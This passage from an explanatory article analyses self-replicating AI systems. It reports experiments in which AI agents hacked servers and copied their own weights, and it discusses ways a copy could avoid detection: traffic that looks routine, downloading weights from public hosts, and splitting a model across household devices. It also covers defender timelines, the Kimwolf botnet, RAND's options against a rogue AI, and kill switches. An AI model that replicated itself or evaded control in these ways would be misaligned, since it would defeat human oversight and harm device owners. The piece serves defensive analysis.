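Suitable chips are scarce too. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have them. They think finding servers that are both reachable and easy to break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a test. The copying may finish within an hour, but the model then has to keep running, and a company that pays for expensive chips is likely to notice when somebody else is using them.

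The objection is weaker for companies that have the hardware a copy would need. A 119 GB transfer would stand out in a law firm, but a law firm probably has no chips that could run the model. Companies with such chips often move large model files and start new inference servers, so the same transfer could look like ordinary work. Air and colleagues also found that their agents varied in how they copied and set up the model, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches every attempt.

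### Smaller models and cheaper machines

A smaller system could also avoid the problem. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its attempts, is small enough to run on a good consumer graphics card, according to a threshold that Air and colleagues take from Epoch AI. Many people have such cards at home, where nobody monitors the network.

Some systems could download their weights from a legitimate website instead of sending them from one victim to the next. When Palisade's agents downloaded an open-weight model from Hugging Face, each new machine fetched its own copy. Network monitoring would show a large download but no suspicious link between the infected machines. Hugging Face could take down the model, but other people would still have copies.

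A third possibility is to divide one model among devices that are too weak to run it alone, as Anthropic did with 15 television boxes that cost about $825 in total. At 0.39 tokens a second, the boxes could generate about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words, which is very little for an agent that writes out its reasoning before every action. A network of 1.8 million such boxes would make 120,000 groups and could generate about 47,000 tokens a second, if boxes in different homes could exchange data as quickly as Anthropic's did, which is doubtful. Even then, each group would take a month to write what a fast data-centre chip can write in hours.

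These replies answer the objection for small models, but only partly for large ones. GLM-5.2 could direct the whole sequence in Anthropic's test but was far too big for the devices. It is therefore still reasonable for Watkins to doubt that anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could replicate. A system that survived on household devices would probably be much less capable than the models developers worry most about losing. It could still do harm, since ordinary botnets do a great deal of harm without any intelligence.

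### How fast defenders would have to work

Suppose that a system starts on 100 devices and doubles every three days. The three days are an assumption. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports only that such a system might take days to double. If nobody removes any copies, the number of infected devices after t days is

N(t) = 100 × 2^(t/3)

After 42 days the system has doubled 14 times and runs on 1,638,400 devices.

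To grow at that rate, each infected device has to infect an average of (ln 2)/3 = 0.231 others a day. It therefore takes a device 1/0.231 = 4.3 days to produce one replacement for itself. If defenders clean devices in less time than that on average, the population shrinks. If they take an average of L days, the number becomes

N(t) = 100 × e^((0.231 − 1/L) × t)

which gives these results:

| Average time until a device is cleaned | Infected devices after 42 days |
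|---|---|
| Never | 1.6 million |
| 30 days | 400,000 |
| 10 days | 25,000 |
| 4.3 days | 100 |
| 3 days | About 1 |

Starting late prolongs the cleanup. If defenders began only when the system had reached 1.6 million devices, and cleaned each in three days on average, they would need about 140 days to reach the last one. They could not safely stop sooner, because a few surviving copies could start the growth again.

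Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and the owner of a television box may never detect one. Patching helps by making the next victim harder to find. If patching lengthened the doubling time to six days, defenders would have 8.7 days to clean each device instead of 4.3.

Real growth would also slow as the system ran out of devices it could break into. Palisade's public simulator uses the success rates and copying times from the experiments, but with an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in this simulation. Starting from one copy, that is nearly 14 doublings, about as many as in the example above, but each takes 53 minutes instead of three days. To stop this growth, defenders would have to clean each machine within about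 76 minutes on average.

Palisade calls the result an upper limit, because the test machines were poorly defended and the agents knew which ones to attack. The amount of hardware needed makes it even less realistic. If every copy ran Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Opus installed in the experiments, 13,000 copies would need 26,000 H100 chips. Renting that many would cost at least $65,000 an hour, so their owners would be unlikely to overlook the loss. The simulation also seems to give every copy Opus's success rate, although Qwen did much worse.

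### What happened to Kimwolf

Botnets provide evidence about removing unwanted software from other people's devices. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android television boxes, had infected more than 1.8 million devices by December 2025, according to the Chinese security laboratory XLab (Paganini, 2025, *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS*). Its operators had sent over 1.7 billion commands to flood websites and networks with traffic. The infected devices contacted one of its control addresses so often that the address briefly ranked above Google in a list of the internet's most popular domains.

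Defenders attacked Kimwolf's control servers, the machines from which the botnet's operators send orders. Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks* reports that the botnet came back after several disruptions, and that its operators had moved to a naming system built on the Ethereum blockchain to make the next takedown harder. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) put the botnet at more than 2 million devices by mid-January. On 3 February 2026, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, found a new variant with a function added in response to takedown efforts in December.

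The 1988 worm was much easier to remove than malware on television boxes, because the infected machines had administrators who could read a warning and install a fix, while most owners of the boxes don't know that anything is wrong. Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) describes a second large botnet whose software comes pre-installed on many Android boxes, and reports that the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind it.

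An AI system that spread in the same way would be harder to remove. A conventional botnet does little without orders, so seizing its control servers can make it harmless even while the devices stay infected. Copies that each run their own model would not need orders. Kimwolf's developers had to work out a response to each takedown and write new code, and a capable model might do this much faster. There might also be no human operators to arrest, or to expose one another. Kimwolf's operators gave Krebs on Security a clue to who ran Badbox 2.0 by boasting that they had broken into its control panel.

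A replicating model would have weaknesses that Kimwolf lacks. Ordinary malware is small and can sit idle until it gets an order, whereas a language model fills a device's memory and keeps its processor busy. An owner may unplug a television box that has become too slow to play a film. A model divided among 15 boxes could stop working when one of them disappeared, unless the system kept spare copies of each part. If weak devices depend on a few stronger ones for their reasoning, as in the Toronto worm, defenders can disable many devices by finding the machines that hold the model.

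### If a system had already spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options for the United States to respond alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

The most destructive option for shutting down an escaped AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can ruin the electronics attached to them. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody can predict how much equipment would fail. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the AI, and people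 would need electricity to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would be better where the targets are known.

The second option is to shut down the internet. The US government could try to do this in several ways:

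- Make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. The government would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
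- Physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than a thousand of these, besides over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Shutting down the internet would at best stop an escaped system's copies from spreading and coordinating. The existing copies would keep running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces.

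The third option is to send other AI tools after the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To succeed, a hunter might need so much independence that its makers could not control it. However, it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. Defenders could also end up having to remove their own self-replicating software as well as the rogue AI. A built-in off switch would reduce that danger, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

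Vermeer looked only at the extreme case in which an escaped system is already everywhere. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable in that case, and that governments should plan a joint response beforehand and try hardest to prevent the situation from arising. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, and he doesn't claim that an escaped system could never be stopped.

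Planning would have to include how to establish who or what is responsible for an attack. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution turned out to be a key need, because the international response depended on it. A government that wrongly blamed another state might lose the cooperation it needed to shut down machines there. Palisade's test chain crossed four countries in under three hours, and its researchers told The Decoder's readers to expect a jurisdictional nightmare.

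### Measures that work earlier

Companies and governments have more practical options while there are few copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that advanced systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off, and companies are building narrower controls instead. The software company MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. But a copy running its own weights on a stolen server would keep running without those credentials, although it would lose access to the systems they open.

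Controls built into chips would cover more of the machines an escaped system might use. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If licences had to be renewed regularly, a stolen server would stop working when its licence expired. Simple versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would have to be much harder to circumvent, and countries would need to ensure that all cutting-edge chips had them. The scheme would not affect chips already sold without the feature, or television boxes.

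The most useful countermeasure depends on how the system spreads. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on three forms it could take: a slow "digital slime mold" on badly secured devices, a strong hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, or a model that tricks people into giving it computing credits. Cloud companies could make the third harder by checking their customers' identities and sources of money. Data centre operators can patch their servers and look for chips doing unexplained work.

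Household devices are the hardest case because there are so many of them and almost nobody is responsible for repairing them. Each one is worth little to an attacker, but Kimwolf infected two million. Manufacturers could supply updates for longer, and internet providers could warn customers or disconnect infected devices. Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect, but also want people to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".
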